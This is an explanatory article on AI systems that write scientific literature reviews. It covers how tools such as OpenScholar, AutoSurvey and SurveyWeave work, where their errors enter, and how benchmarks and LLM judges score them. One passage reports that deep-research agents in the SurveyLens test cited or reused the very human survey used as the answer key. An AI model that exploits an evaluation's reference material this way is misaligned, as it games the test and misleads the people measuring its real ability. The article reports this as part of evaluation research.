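# Can AI systems write scientific literature reviews, and could automated reviews degrade scientific knowledge?

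## What a literature review is and how AI systems write one

A literature review, which computer scientists usually call a survey, is an article that gathers, organises and assesses existing research instead of reporting new results. Researchers read reviews to enter an unfamiliar field or keep up with their own. Health services rely on them to decide which treatments to recommend. A good review can also stop a team from spending years on an experiment that someone has already done.

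Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text to read and write language, can now produce literature reviews in minutes or hours. People disagree about how much of the job they do. A review is useful because its author has judged which studies matter and how they fit together, and critics suspect that LLMs mostly describe one paper after another in fluent prose. Some also worry that if reviews take almost no effort to produce, errors and repetition could accumulate in the published record faster than anyone can remove them.

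AI systems are attractive for this work because researchers publish papers faster than people can review them. In four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online paper repository, the average number of new papers rose from 580 a week in the first seven months of 2023 to 1,377 a week in the same months of 2026, according to *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A full systematic review, the strictest kind, often takes more than two years after its plan is published, according to *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces reviews of health research. The AI system that Zhang and colleagues built, also called SurveyWeave, writes a survey in about 113 minutes for about $28. Its surveys are very different from systematic reviews, because they cover AI papers broadly and follow no published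 plan.

### Kinds of review

Reviews differ mainly in how much of the procedure their authors fix in advance. In a narrative review, the authors fix very little. They read what they judge relevant, discuss what they find important and arrange it as they see fit. *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?* uses the term for reviews without a predefined and documented procedure. Bethiun, Ananth and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature*, call narrative reviews the most common type of review in medical journals. The computer-science surveys that most AI systems imitate are also narrative reviews.

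This looseness is useful when a field needs an expert to explain why its results look so confused, which more data will not do. *The scope of health professions education requires complementary and diverse approaches* quotes Greenhalgh and colleagues, who say the main contribution of narrative reviews is "deepening understanding". But a reader cannot tell why a study is missing. Bethiun and colleagues point out that the author's prior beliefs can determine which studies appear and how much each one counts.

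A systematic review follows a written protocol for finding, selecting and assessing every study on a defined question. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, name eligibility criteria set in advance as one of the features that separate it from a narrative review. Setting the criteria first helps prevent known results from influencing which studies reviewers include. Suppose a review is meant to test whether text-message reminders reduce missed clinic appointments. A reviewer who already knows that the largest trial found no effect could, without intending to be dishonest, choose an age limit that excludes it. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, therefore recommend writing the protocol without knowledge of the available studies, though they concede that some prior knowledge is often inevitable.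 They also recommend that at least two people independently select studies, extract data and rate the certainty of the evidence, and Cochrane will not publish a review by one person.

A meta-analysis is a statistical combination of the results of several studies of one question, and it often forms one step of a systematic review. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe most methods as variations on a weighted average:

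$$\text{combined effect} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the effect that study $i$ found and $W_i$ is its weight. The weight is very often 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error, a measure of how uncertain its estimate is, so precise studies count for more. Suppose one trial finds that reminders cut missed appointments by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and a smaller trial finds a cut of 4 points, with a standard error of 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the combined effect is (10 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 0.3125, or 8.8 points, compared with 7 for a plain average.

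That calculation assumes both trials measure the same true effect. If the effect differs between clinics, reviewers can use a random-effects model, which generally brings the weights closer together and would move the result towards 7. The combined figure therefore depends partly on the reviewers' judgment about whether the effect varies. Deeks and colleagues open their chapter with the heading "Do not start here!", because a combined figure can badly mislead readers if the reviewers mishandled the question, the selection of studies or the data.

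A protocol also doesn't guarantee that readers can follow a review's reasoning. Campbell and colleagues audited public-health systematic reviews that combined their studies in prose and found that 95% did not describe their method of synthesis and 43% gave no transparent link between the data and the conclusions (cited in Bethiun and colleagues).

### From the question to the text

A systematic review follows a set sequence of stages, and a narrative reviewer does most of the same things less formally. The sequence is much the same outside medicine. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research*, for example, describes a similar one for laboratory studies.

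Cochrane (2024) treats choosing the question as the first and most important decision in a review, since it determines which studies are eligible and what to search for. For a treatment, reviewers usually specify the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For the question about reminders, they need to decide whether to include children, whose parents receive the message, and whether a phone call counts as a reminder. Each decision changes which studies the review covers.

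Reviewers then search several databases, using every synonym they can think of. Lasserson and colleagues tell them not to restrict the search by language or publication status. Unpublished trials matter because whether a trial is published can depend on its results.

The search returns far more studies than the reviewers want, so they screen them to decide which meet the criteria for inclusion. They read titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the studies that remain. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and two people working independently missed 3%. It is fair to compare an AI screener with either figure, because a team in a hurry often has only one person available to screen.

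The reviewers then extract data from each included study, copying results and study details into a fixed table, such as how many patients took part, what the message said, and how many people in each group missed their appointment. In critical appraisal, they judge how far to believe those numbers. They check, for example, whether chance decided who received a reminder or the clinic picked the patients it thought would respond, and whether the trial lost track of a third of its participants. Cochrane requires reviewers to choose the tool for this assessment, and the criteria for a judgement such as "high risk" of bias, before they start.

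The two main kinds of review differ most in how they organise the material. A systematic reviewer groups studies by the comparisons in the protocol, whereas someone writing a broad survey has to invent the groups. A survey of methods for making LLMs more accurate could group them by technique, by date or by the type of mistake each method addresses. Zhang and colleagues observe that sub-areas of a topic overlap and can be validly arranged in several ways, some much easier to follow than others.

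Synthesis means combining studies to draw conclusions that none of them states alone. Suppose reminders helped in every clinic where patients waited months for an appointment and in none where they waited days. No single trial could reveal that pattern, but someone who had read them all might notice it and suspect a cause. The criteria for a survey's academic value in *DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) include comparing methods in depth, explaining why they differ and identifying gaps in the evidence.

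Reviewers write the text last, and careless wording can make a review's conclusions wrong even when the search was thorough. For example, if the evidence covers only clinics with long waiting lists, it would be wrong to write that reminders "work" without mentioning that limit. Drafting can also show that a category is empty or that two categories are the same, and reviewers then return to the outline or the databases.

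### Why a review has no answer key

Solving a stated problem is a different task. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

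Some parts of a review have right answers, such as whether a reference exists or a number in a table matches the paper, and a computer can redo a weighted average. But most of a review's value lies in selection and judgement, on which two competent teams can defensibly differ. SurveyWeave reports that, on average across 36 topics, it judged 5,392 papers per topic, kept 1,187 as core papers and another 395 as background, and cited 157 in the finished text. It therefore left out nine in ten of the papers it had accepted. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether it cited the right ones, though a program can confirm that they exist.

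Systematic reviews are the most rule-bound kind of review, but preparing one still "involves many judgements", as Lasserson and colleagues write. Deeks and colleagues say the same of meta-analysis, and recommend rerunning the calculation under different choices to see whether the finding holds.

People who test AI systems often use a published human review, the source review, as the answer key. Zhang and colleagues object that comparing an AI's review with a single human survey rewards resemblance to that survey instead of quality. An AI system could lose marks for finding an important paper that the human authors overlooked.

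People who share a set of criteria can evidently apply them alike when judging a review, so its quality is not a matter of taste. For *DeepSurvey-Bench*, three graduate students independently scored human-written surveys on seven criteria. Their agreement reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It is harder to establish whether those are the right criteria.

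### How AI systems write reviews

*SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written surveys in several disciplines, sorts the systems into three groups: plain LLMs, programs that researchers built specially to generate surveys, and general deep-research agents. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps, such as searches and file edits, by itself.)

A user can ask a plain LLM for a review. Unless the model can search, it writes from what it learned in training, and where a reference is needed it produces one that looks plausible. That reference may be fabricated, meaning that the publication does not exist. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, made up 78–90% of its citations. Plain models also write short reviews. In *SurveyLens*, the surveys by Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 9% as long as the human-written ones, while those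 by AutoSurvey, a special-purpose program, were four times as long.

Most other designs start from retrieval-augmented generation: the program first fetches documents and the model then writes an answer based on them.

#### OpenScholar: retrieve, draft, criticise, revise

OpenScholar shows the basic loop. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several other institutions built it to answer research questions with fairly long, cited responses. It does not produce whole surveys.

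The program stores 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words each. A retrieval model converts each passage and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The program also adds the ten most cited papers for each keyword from a search of Semantic Scholar, a large research database, and ten results from a web search of academic sites.

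That leaves hundreds of passages, many of them irrelevant. A second model, the reranker, reads each passage together with the question and scores the passage for relevance. The program raises the scores of passages from highly cited papers somewhat and keeps the highest-scoring passages, with no more than three from any one paper.

The LLM then writes a first draft with citations to the retrieved passages, followed by up to three sentences criticizing that draft. If it criticizes the draft for, say, covering results from only one type of task, it also writes a new search query, and the program fetches more passages before the model revises. After working through its criticisms, the model checks that every claim that needs support has a citation and adds any that are missing.

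This design removes most causes of invented references, but subtler mistakes can still occur. One LLM writes, criticises and checks the draft, so a misreading may well go uncorrected. Giving extra weight to highly cited papers favours older, better-known work over, say, a recent correction of it. When the model adds a citation after writing a sentence, the result may be an unsupported citation, meaning a reference to a real publication that does not back the claim.

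Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that the journal *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper. Ai2 has since extended the approach to Asta, which generates reports, and DR Tulu, which gathers information over several rounds of search.

#### AutoSurvey: an outline, then many writers at once

A fifty-page survey is too long to write in one such loop. *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) set an early pattern for longer surveys by producing an outline first and then drafting the parts in parallel. Zhang and colleagues reran the released program in 2026 with a current model, and they describe in some detail how it works.

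The program fetches 1,500 papers on the topic and passes them to the LLM in chunks. The model drafts an outline from each chunk and merges the outlines into one. The program then fetches 60 papers for each subsection, and the model writes the subsections in parallel, using separate calls. Finally, the model goes over the citations and smooths the transitions between passages.

Drafting subsections in parallel saves time, but each model call cannot see what the others are writing. Two subsections may therefore describe the same paper twice or contradict each other, and a pattern that runs through both is easy to miss. The released code also works only from abstracts, since it contains a loader for full texts but never calls it. It links citations even more crudely, by matching each title the model cites to the nearest title in its database. Zhang and colleagues had to fix places where the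 program had treated mathematical notation in brackets as the title of a paper. If the model gets a title partly wrong, the same matching could produce a reference to a real but different paper, which a reader is less likely to notice than a reference to a paper that does not exist.

Later programs changed different parts of the process. SurveyForge (2025) models its outlines on those of human-written surveys, using an index of 12,756 of them. The system in *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reads full texts, writes structured notes on each paper's methods, assumptions and limitations, and compares papers within clusters before it starts drafting. It checks the citations after every paragraph and has the model rewrite any that fail.

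#### SurveyWeave: three agents that send work back

In AutoSurvey and similar systems, each stage runs once. If the search misses a line of research, the outline leaves it out, and later stages are unlikely to recover it. SurveyWeave, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, lets later stages correct earlier ones. It has three agents, one each for the papers, the outline and the text, and runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with GPT-6 Luna for sorting the papers.

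The paper agent first searches for papers by keyword and by meaning. Having an LLM judge every candidate would cost too much, so the LLM labels about 500 papers, and the program fits simple statistical models to those labels and uses them to rank the rest. The LLM works down the ranking in batches of 100 and stops after two consecutive batches with fewer than 4% relevant papers. It tags each of these relevant papers, called core papers, with the concepts it covers. To include the classics, the agent then adds background papers, which are the works the core papers cite most often. It adds up to 16 times the square root of the number of core papers, so a topic with 400 core papers can have 320 background papers.

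The outline agent groups the tags into at most 200 clusters of concepts. It consults the web and earlier surveys, sketches three outlines that each divide the field on a different principle, then chooses one and adds useful parts of the others. The paper agent then sorts papers into sections. For each section, it ranks the candidates by citation count, or by an LLM's quality score if they are too new to have many citations, and picks three to ten from the top 30. The text agent writes a short trial draft to expose overlaps. A fresh copy of the model then writes each section in turn, given the finished text of all the earlier ones.

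Zhang and colleagues found that LLM agents tend to accept whatever input they receive, so they required the agents to check each other's work. The paper agent reports sections that lack evidence, and the outline agent merges or narrows them. If there is too little evidence for a planned comparison, the text agent can ask for more papers. Near the end, the paper agent compares claims in the survey with the full text of the cited papers, and the agents repeat this review for up to three rounds while serious problems remain. When the agents could check only their own work, an automatic score for the reliability of the evidence fell by 6.8 points out of 100.

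Even so, the system judges importance largely by citation counts and an LLM's assessment of new papers. Its agents read most papers only as summaries that an LLM wrote beforehand. The paper database begins in 2023 and covers mainly four categories of computer science, so older work can enter only if recent papers cite it.

#### Deep-research assistants and coding agents

Someone without a specialized program can use a deep-research assistant such as OpenAI's Deep Research or Google's Gemini Deep Research. The assistant plans searches, reads the results, searches again and writes a report with citations. Unlike OpenScholar, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, it chooses what to look up next and when to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe these tools as designed for reports based on dozens of web pages, whereas a survey draws on hundreds or thousands of papers.

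A coding agent is a general assistant that can also run commands and edit files. To compare one with SurveyWeave, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the same topics, web search, a command line and typesetting tools, and let it choose all the literature. An agent with these tools can keep notes in files, write a script to look up its references and compile the finished document. Zhang and colleagues accepted a survey only if every citation led to an entry in the bibliography. This rule catches citations that have no bibliography entry, but it doesn't test whether an entry supports the sentence that cites it.

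Both kinds of agent reintroduce an old problem with narrative reviews. The agent decides when to stop searching, and readers cannot see which searches it did not run.

### Where errors enter

Yang and colleagues attribute shallow surveys to systems that read only abstracts and process each paper in isolation. They attribute bad citations to imprecise searches and to references that a system adds after writing the text. These problems arise in the middle and at the end of the process, but errors can enter at other stages too, and some are much harder than others for a reader of the finished text to find.

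| Stage | Typical error | Can a reader find it in the finished text? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The system answers a broader or neighbouring question | Yes, if the reader compares the text with the request |
| Search | A relevant study never turns up | Only with independent knowledge of the field |
| Screening | The system drops a relevant study or lets in work from a neighbouring topic | Strays are visible; dropped studies are not |
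| Extraction | The system takes a wrong number, or misses a condition that the abstract omits | Yes, by opening the cited paper |
| Critical appraisal | A weak study counts as much as a strong one | Only by reading the studies themselves |
| Organisation | Categories overlap, or a line of work has no place | Overlap is visible; a missing category often is not |
| Synthesis | The text lists papers and misses a conflict or pattern among them | The listing is visible; the missed pattern is not |
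| Writing | Fabricated references, unsupported citations, claims wider than the evidence | Yes, with a search for each reference and a reading of each source |

Fabricated references have drawn a lot of attention, and they are among the easiest of these errors to detect, since a reader can search for the cited paper. Omissions are much harder to detect, because measuring them requires a list of what the review should have contained.

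### Recall, precision and how losses compound

Suppose such a list exists and holds 20 relevant papers. An AI system selects 30 papers, 15 of which are on the list. Its recall, the share of the relevant items that it finds, is 15/20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of the items it selects that are relevant, is 15/30, or 50%. Testers often fold the two into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

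$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.75}{0.50 + 0.75} = 0.60$$

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. A system that returned all 10,000 papers in a database would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.2%. The ordinary average of those is about 50%, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.4%.

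F1 weights a missed paper and an irrelevant one equally, but reviewers consider a missed paper worse. Under Cochrane's search standards, they should maximise sensitivity (another word for recall) and only aim for reasonable precision. Screening can remove irrelevant papers later, but it can't recover papers that the search missed. Suppose there are 20 relevant papers. A search that returns 12 papers, all relevant, has an F1 of 0.75. A search that returns 100 papers, including all 20 relevant ones, has an F1 of only 0.33, yet anyone starting a systematic review would prefer it.

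Nobody knows the true list of relevant papers, so recall usually means the share of the source review's included papers that a system finds. Recall and precision also have different meanings when researchers assess finished text. In the scoring method that Yang and colleagues take from AutoSurvey, citation recall measures whether a survey's claims are supported by their citations, and citation precision measures whether the cited papers are relevant to the claims. A system can score well on both even if it missed half the literature.

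Recall at one stage is a poor guide to the quality of a whole review, because each stage works on what the previous one passed along. For example, suppose there are 100 relevant studies. The search finds 90% of them, screening keeps 95% of those, extraction gets the main result right for 90% of what is left, and the text reports 95% of those results correctly. Each rate is high, but their product (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) is 0.73, so 27 of the 100 studies are missing from the review or wrong in it. If the screening were done by the single human screener from Gartlehner's trial, who missed 13%, only 67 studies would be reported correctly. With ten steps that each preserve 95%, the number would be 60.

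Multiplying the rates is exact only if each rate describes the studies that reached that stage, so rates from separate tests can mislead when multiplied. For example, an obscure paper with a confusing results table may be hard both to find and to read. If the search misses such papers, extraction will be more accurate on the remaining ones than a test on all the papers would predict. Feedback between stages also changes the result. When SurveyWeave's text agent requests more papers, it can recover some that the first search missed.

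The effect of missing studies depends on which ones are missing. Leaving the smaller reminder trial out of the earlier calculation raises the combined effect from 8.8 points to 10, and a reader has no way of telling that the trial is missing. Evidence from human reviewing is mixed on how often such gaps change a conclusion. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* reports an earlier finding that a single screener missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). It also cites Shemilt, who found that single screening aided by prioritisation software changed no conclusions, and Pham, who found that single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

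## Automatic scoring of whole AI-written surveys

Experts need hours to read a fifty-page survey, so developers mostly compare their systems automatically, in three ways. A program can count the words that an AI survey shares with a human survey on the same topic. It can also count the references and headings they share. Or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text, can grade the AI survey against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. The same system can lead on one of these measures and do badly on another.

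### Shared words

ROUGE is the usual measure of shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, recall is the share of the human text's words or pairs that also occur in the AI text, and precision is the share of the AI text's words or pairs that also occur in the human text.

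Suppose a human survey contains the sentence "reminders reduce missed appointments" and an AI survey has "reminders rarely reduce missed appointments". All four words of the human sentence appear in the AI sentence, so ROUGE-1 recall is 100% and precision is 4/5, or 80%. ROUGE-2 is lower, with a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/4, because "rarely" splits the word pair "reminders reduce". The AI sentence still scores well, although it nearly contradicts the human one. A fair paraphrase, such as "Text messages lower non-attendance", would score zero.

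ROUGE recall also tends to rise with length. In *STRUCTSURVEY*, Pedinotti and Santus (2026) tested whether a system writes better surveys if it first extracts methods, tasks and datasets from abstracts and maps how they relate. They gave the system only the abstracts of the papers cited by each of 33 human-written surveys in computational linguistics. They compared it with a version of SurveyForge that lacked the extraction step and used the same small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Extraction raised ROUGE-1 recall from 41.9% to 44.8% and ROUGE-2 recall from 11.5% to 12.5%, while precision stayed about the same.

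But the new system also wrote about 270 more words per survey, which gave it more chances to match the human authors' vocabulary. Pedinotti and Santus checked this by ranking the 33 topics by gain in length and by gain in ROUGE. The correlation between the rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.67 for ROUGE-1 and 0.39 for ROUGE-2. Length accounts for some of the improvement, though probably not all.

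ROUGE can even rank a weak model above a strong one. In *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2024) had five LLMs write reviews of about 1,000 words on the topics of 1,105 articles from Annual Reviews, a non-profit publisher of invited expert reviews. GPT-4 extracted ten key points from each human article, and GPT-4o checked how many of them the AI review covered. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 62%, the most of the five, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small Meta model, covered 29%. But Llama scored higher on ROUGE-L, with 15.5% to Claude's 14.4%. Claude's 62% is inflated, because the models were given the human article's abstract.

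### Shared references and headings

Tang and colleagues also provide an early baseline for how often models cite real studies. They asked the same models, without any search tool, for the ten studies most relevant to each topic. A program looked up every reference in Semantic Scholar and counted it as real if the title and at least one other detail matched, or if three other details did. It counted 52% of Claude's references as real, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22% for GPT-4o. When the models cited studies while writing a review, these shares rose to 59%, 53% and 51%, respectively. Three people checked 100 of the references by hand, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 86.

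The real references were mostly famous papers. Those that Claude and DeepSeek-V3 got right averaged about 650 to 2,300 citations, depending on the discipline. A model working from memory therefore tended to cite papers that a newcomer could easily have found.

When a system retrieves its papers from a database, most of its references exist, so testers can check whether it chose the ones a human expert would. In *SurveyAgent-HKA*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) compared their system's references with those in 20 human-written surveys in computer science and 10 in medicine. The system, also called SurveyAgent-HKA, searches several databases, imitates the outlines of related human surveys and revises its draft using peer reviewers' comments on published surveys. It ran on small models from 2024. In computer science, 15% of its references also appeared in the human survey, and it found 20%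 of the human survey's references. For AutoSurvey, the figures were 7% and 11%. SurveyAgent-HKA did slightly better in medicine, at 17% and 23%.

These numbers look very poor, but experts also differ in what they cite. Without a figure for how much experts' citations overlap, we can't tell whether 20% is a failure.

Comparing headings has a similar problem. SurveyAgent-HKA's main headings matched the human ones with an F1 of 38% in computer science, and most matches came at the beginning and end, where nearly every survey has an introduction and a conclusion. When the system wasn't given sample outlines from human surveys, the F1 fell to 31%. The samples evidently taught it how people arrange surveys, but the score doesn't measure whether they also helped it explain the subject.

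*SurveyLens* extended the comparison beyond computer science. It collected 1,000 human surveys, 100 in each of ten disciplines, and had 11 systems write surveys on 100 of the topics. AutoSurvey wrote seven times as many paragraphs as the human authors, and one of its introductions was 27 times as long as the original. To keep such padding from raising scores, *SurveyLens* matched each AI section with at most one human section and deducted marks for repetition. The best systems averaged only 0.15 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1.

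SciSage, a program in which several agents write a survey together, was one of the two best. It also came first on a looser measure of how closely its passages resembled human ones. Yet an LLM judge ranked it among the weaker programs, and in an example examined in the paper, its survey followed a generic template and left out the human survey's central contributions.

Systems with web access can also find the human-written survey that testers are using as the answer key. *SurveyLens* identified 93 cases, among roughly 200 surveys by deep-research agents, in which the agent had cited or reused the human survey on the same topic. Excluding these cases changed the LLM judge's average by only 0.02 points, but the paper advises caution about the similarity scores.

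### Grades from an LLM judge

A judge that works from a rubric doesn't need a human survey for comparison, so it can reward a good structure that no human author chose. For the same reason, it may fail to detect what is missing. The scores in *SurveyLens* show that this can be a serious problem. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave surveys by the plain LLM Qwen3-Max 4.30 out of 5 for content, just below the top score of 4.31 for Gemini Deep Research, although the Qwen3-Max surveys were only about a fifth as long as the human ones. AutoSurvey's far longer surveys scored 3.67. The judge therefore wasn't simply rewarding length, but it is also very unlikely to have been measuring how well the surveys covered their fields.

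The systems differed much more in their outline scores, with SurveyForge at 4.48, Gemini Deep Research at 4.24 and Qwen3-Max at 2.03. With references included, Gemini Deep Research had the best overall average (3.66), followed by SurveyForge (3.47) and AutoSurvey (3.45), while the plain LLMs scored about 2.4. References were weak in all three groups of systems. Scores also varied by discipline, and AutoSurvey fell from 3.64 in computer science to 2.99 in psychology. The survey programs were at a disadvantage, however, because they ran on a small model while the commercial assistants were tested as sold.

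Measuring how close AI surveys come to human ones requires having the same judges grade both, as DeepSurvey-Bench does. It had three survey programs write with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and averaged the grades of three newer judges: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares the human surveys with the best AI result on each criterion, whichever program and model achieved it.

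| Criterion (scored 1–5) | Best AI result | Human surveys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.67 | 4.85 | 0.18 |
| Structure | 4.41 | 4.80 | 0.39 |
| Relevance | 4.36 | 4.83 | 0.47 |
| Future work | 4.12 | 4.60 | 0.48 |
| Language fluency | 4.24 | 4.75 | 0.51 |
| Clarity of objectives | 3.84 | 4.58 | 0.74 |
| Classification and development of methods | 3.98 | 4.74 | 0.76 |
| Datasets and metrics | 3.82 | 4.70 | 0.88 |
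| Research gaps | 3.94 | 4.82 | 0.88 |
| In-depth comparison | 3.62 | 4.56 | 0.94 |
| Critical analysis | 3.63 | 4.70 | 1.07 |

The AI surveys come closest to the human ones on coverage and structure. They are furthest behind on comparing methods and explaining why the methods differ, roughly as critics of AI reviews would predict. However, the judges graded coverage from the text alone, so the coverage gap, the smallest in the table, is also one of the least reliable. The team kept 178 of the 446 human surveys it had scored, generally those with an average of at least 4 out of 5, so the AI systems would presumably look better against an ordinary published survey.

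Pedinotti and Santus found a similar weakness when they scored critical analysis and synthesis separately. They defined critical analysis as engaging with the literature beyond description, and synthesis as identifying patterns and relationships across it. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each graded every survey with two differently worded prompts. The extraction step raised the synthesis score from 3.65 to 3.77, a small but statistically significant gain, while critical analysis went from 3.04 to 3.03. A map of which methods go with which tasks can help a model identify patterns, but apparently doesn't help it assess which results are reliable. The judges graded no human-written surveys, so the scores don't measure how far either system is from human work.

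### SurveyWeave and WeaveEval

All of the results above come from models that their makers have since replaced. The most current test is the one that Zhang and colleagues published with SurveyWeave in November 2026. They object to grading without any human survey because it makes coverage and novelty hard to assess, and their answer is a scoring method called WeaveEval, which draws on several human surveys at once. It scores five dimensions from 0 to 100 and averages them:

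- **Evidence.** A model samples 120 factual claims from each survey and compares them with the full text of the papers cited.
- **Coverage.** A checklist drawn from one to five earlier human surveys names ideas that a newcomer must understand. For a survey of LLM recommendation systems, one item is that changing the order of the candidates can change the model's ranking.
- **Synthesis.** Another checklist covers trade-offs between approaches, and a judge grades the reasoning and the treatment of limitations.
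- **New insight.** The judge receives summaries of the earlier surveys and grades what the AI survey adds to them. It also grades the proposals for future research.
- **Presentation.** This covers organisation, prose, figures, tables and the bibliography.

Zhang and colleagues compared SurveyWeave with seven other systems on 36 topics, mostly in computer science. They ran five of the seven on GPT-6.1 Sol, the same model SurveyWeave used. One of these, TargetedRAG, is a simple baseline in which the model gets 300 abstracts from SurveyWeave's collection and writes the whole survey in a single call. For the other two systems, DAS and InteractiveSurvey, they used surveys that earlier researchers had generated with older models. Those surveys cover 28 of the 36 topics.

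| System | Evidence | Coverage | Synthesis | New insight | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 97.7 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| SurveyForge | 91.7 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 52.1 | 81.3 |
| TargetedRAG | 95.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 74.3 | 63.4 | 81.1 |
| Codex | 83.1 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 76.4 | 65.3 | 79.9 |
| AutoSurvey | 92.5 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 98.3 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 64.6 | 50.3 | 74.4 |
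| DAS (older models) | 77.5 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| InteractiveSurvey (older models) | 35.5 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 50.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 |

SurveyWeave leads SurveyForge by 6.2 points, but by only 3.2 without the score for figures and tables, which SurveyForge doesn't produce. The two score equally on synthesis, and SurveyForge scores higher on new insight. Perhaps more surprisingly, TargetedRAG outscores two of the more elaborate programs despite costing $0.40 per survey, compared with about $28 for SurveyWeave. A strong model given well-chosen abstracts seems to achieve most of the quality of a more elaborate program, though TargetedRAG benefited from SurveyWeave's search.

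The clearest change since Tang and colleagues' study is in how AI systems use sources. In 2024 the best plain model invented about half of its references when asked for a list. In SurveyWeave's surveys, the cited papers fully supported 97.6% of the sampled claims that the judge could check, which is a much stricter test than whether a paper exists. Retrieval probably explains most of the improvement, since SurveyWeave can cite only papers in its collection. Codex, which had to find its own literature on the open web, reached 85.8% and gave an adequate citation for only 64% of the statements that needed one.

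It is less clear whether critical analysis has improved as much. On WeaveEval's measure of critical appraisal, SurveyWeave scored 100 and every other system running on GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 97, compared with 70 for DAS. Newer models may well be better at this, but the measure covers only whether the limitations in a survey are justified, specific and linked to their consequences. A survey could meet that standard without indicating which of two conflicting studies to trust. And if every current system scores near 100, the measure can no longer be used to compare them.

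The coverage score uses two checklists of four to eight items each, so 92.5 means that a survey explained most of a dozen or so core ideas. It doesn't measure whether the system found most of the relevant studies. A survey gets no credit for an idea that no earlier survey contained, and this method couldn't score a survey on a topic that nobody has surveyed before.

WeaveEval also can't show that SurveyWeave writes as well as people do, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run any human surveys through it. Three AI researchers gave SurveyWeave's surveys an average of 4.28 out of 5 across 25 ratings, but they were co-authors and knew which system had written the texts. A 4 on their scale described a survey that is accurate and well organised but "mostly summarizes papers without much insight".

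### How far judges agree with people

LLM judges are much more reliable with detailed instructions. *SurveyLens* compared its judge with PhD-level experts (30 according to the paper, although its results table lists 29). When the judge simply gave each computer-science outline an overall grade, its ranking correlated with the experts' at −0.13, which is no better than chance. With a rubric for the discipline, the correlation rose to 0.77. Across the other nine disciplines it was 0.90, and the judge and the experts agreed on the order of 83% of pairs.

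These figures are for outlines, which the authors chose because agreement was most reliable there. Agreement on content was much weaker. They attribute this partly to the experts, who agreed little with one another about long texts, and partly to superficial structural features that influenced the choices. Yet content matters most for judging whether AI systems can do more than describe.

DeepSurvey-Bench reports better agreement on content. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher graded 40 AI surveys with the same rubric as the judges. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa averaged about 0.85 between people and judges, and 0.82 to 0.85 among the people. The human graders were slightly harsher. They gave the leading program, SurveyX, 3.52 for comparison and critical analysis together, while the judges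 gave it 3.60. This is good evidence that the judges apply the rubric much as people do. However, all 40 surveys were AI-written, so the check can't show whether the judges favour AI text over human text, and the gaps in the table above depend on whether they do.

Even moderate errors matter when systems score close together. Bao and colleagues had two people grade 20 pairs of outlines for similarity on a five-point scale, and their LLM judge's scores differed by an average of 0.70 points from one person's and 0.95 from the other's. In computer science, the judge's scores for SurveyAgent-HKA and SurveyX were only 0.3 points apart. Averaging over many surveys cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for one style.

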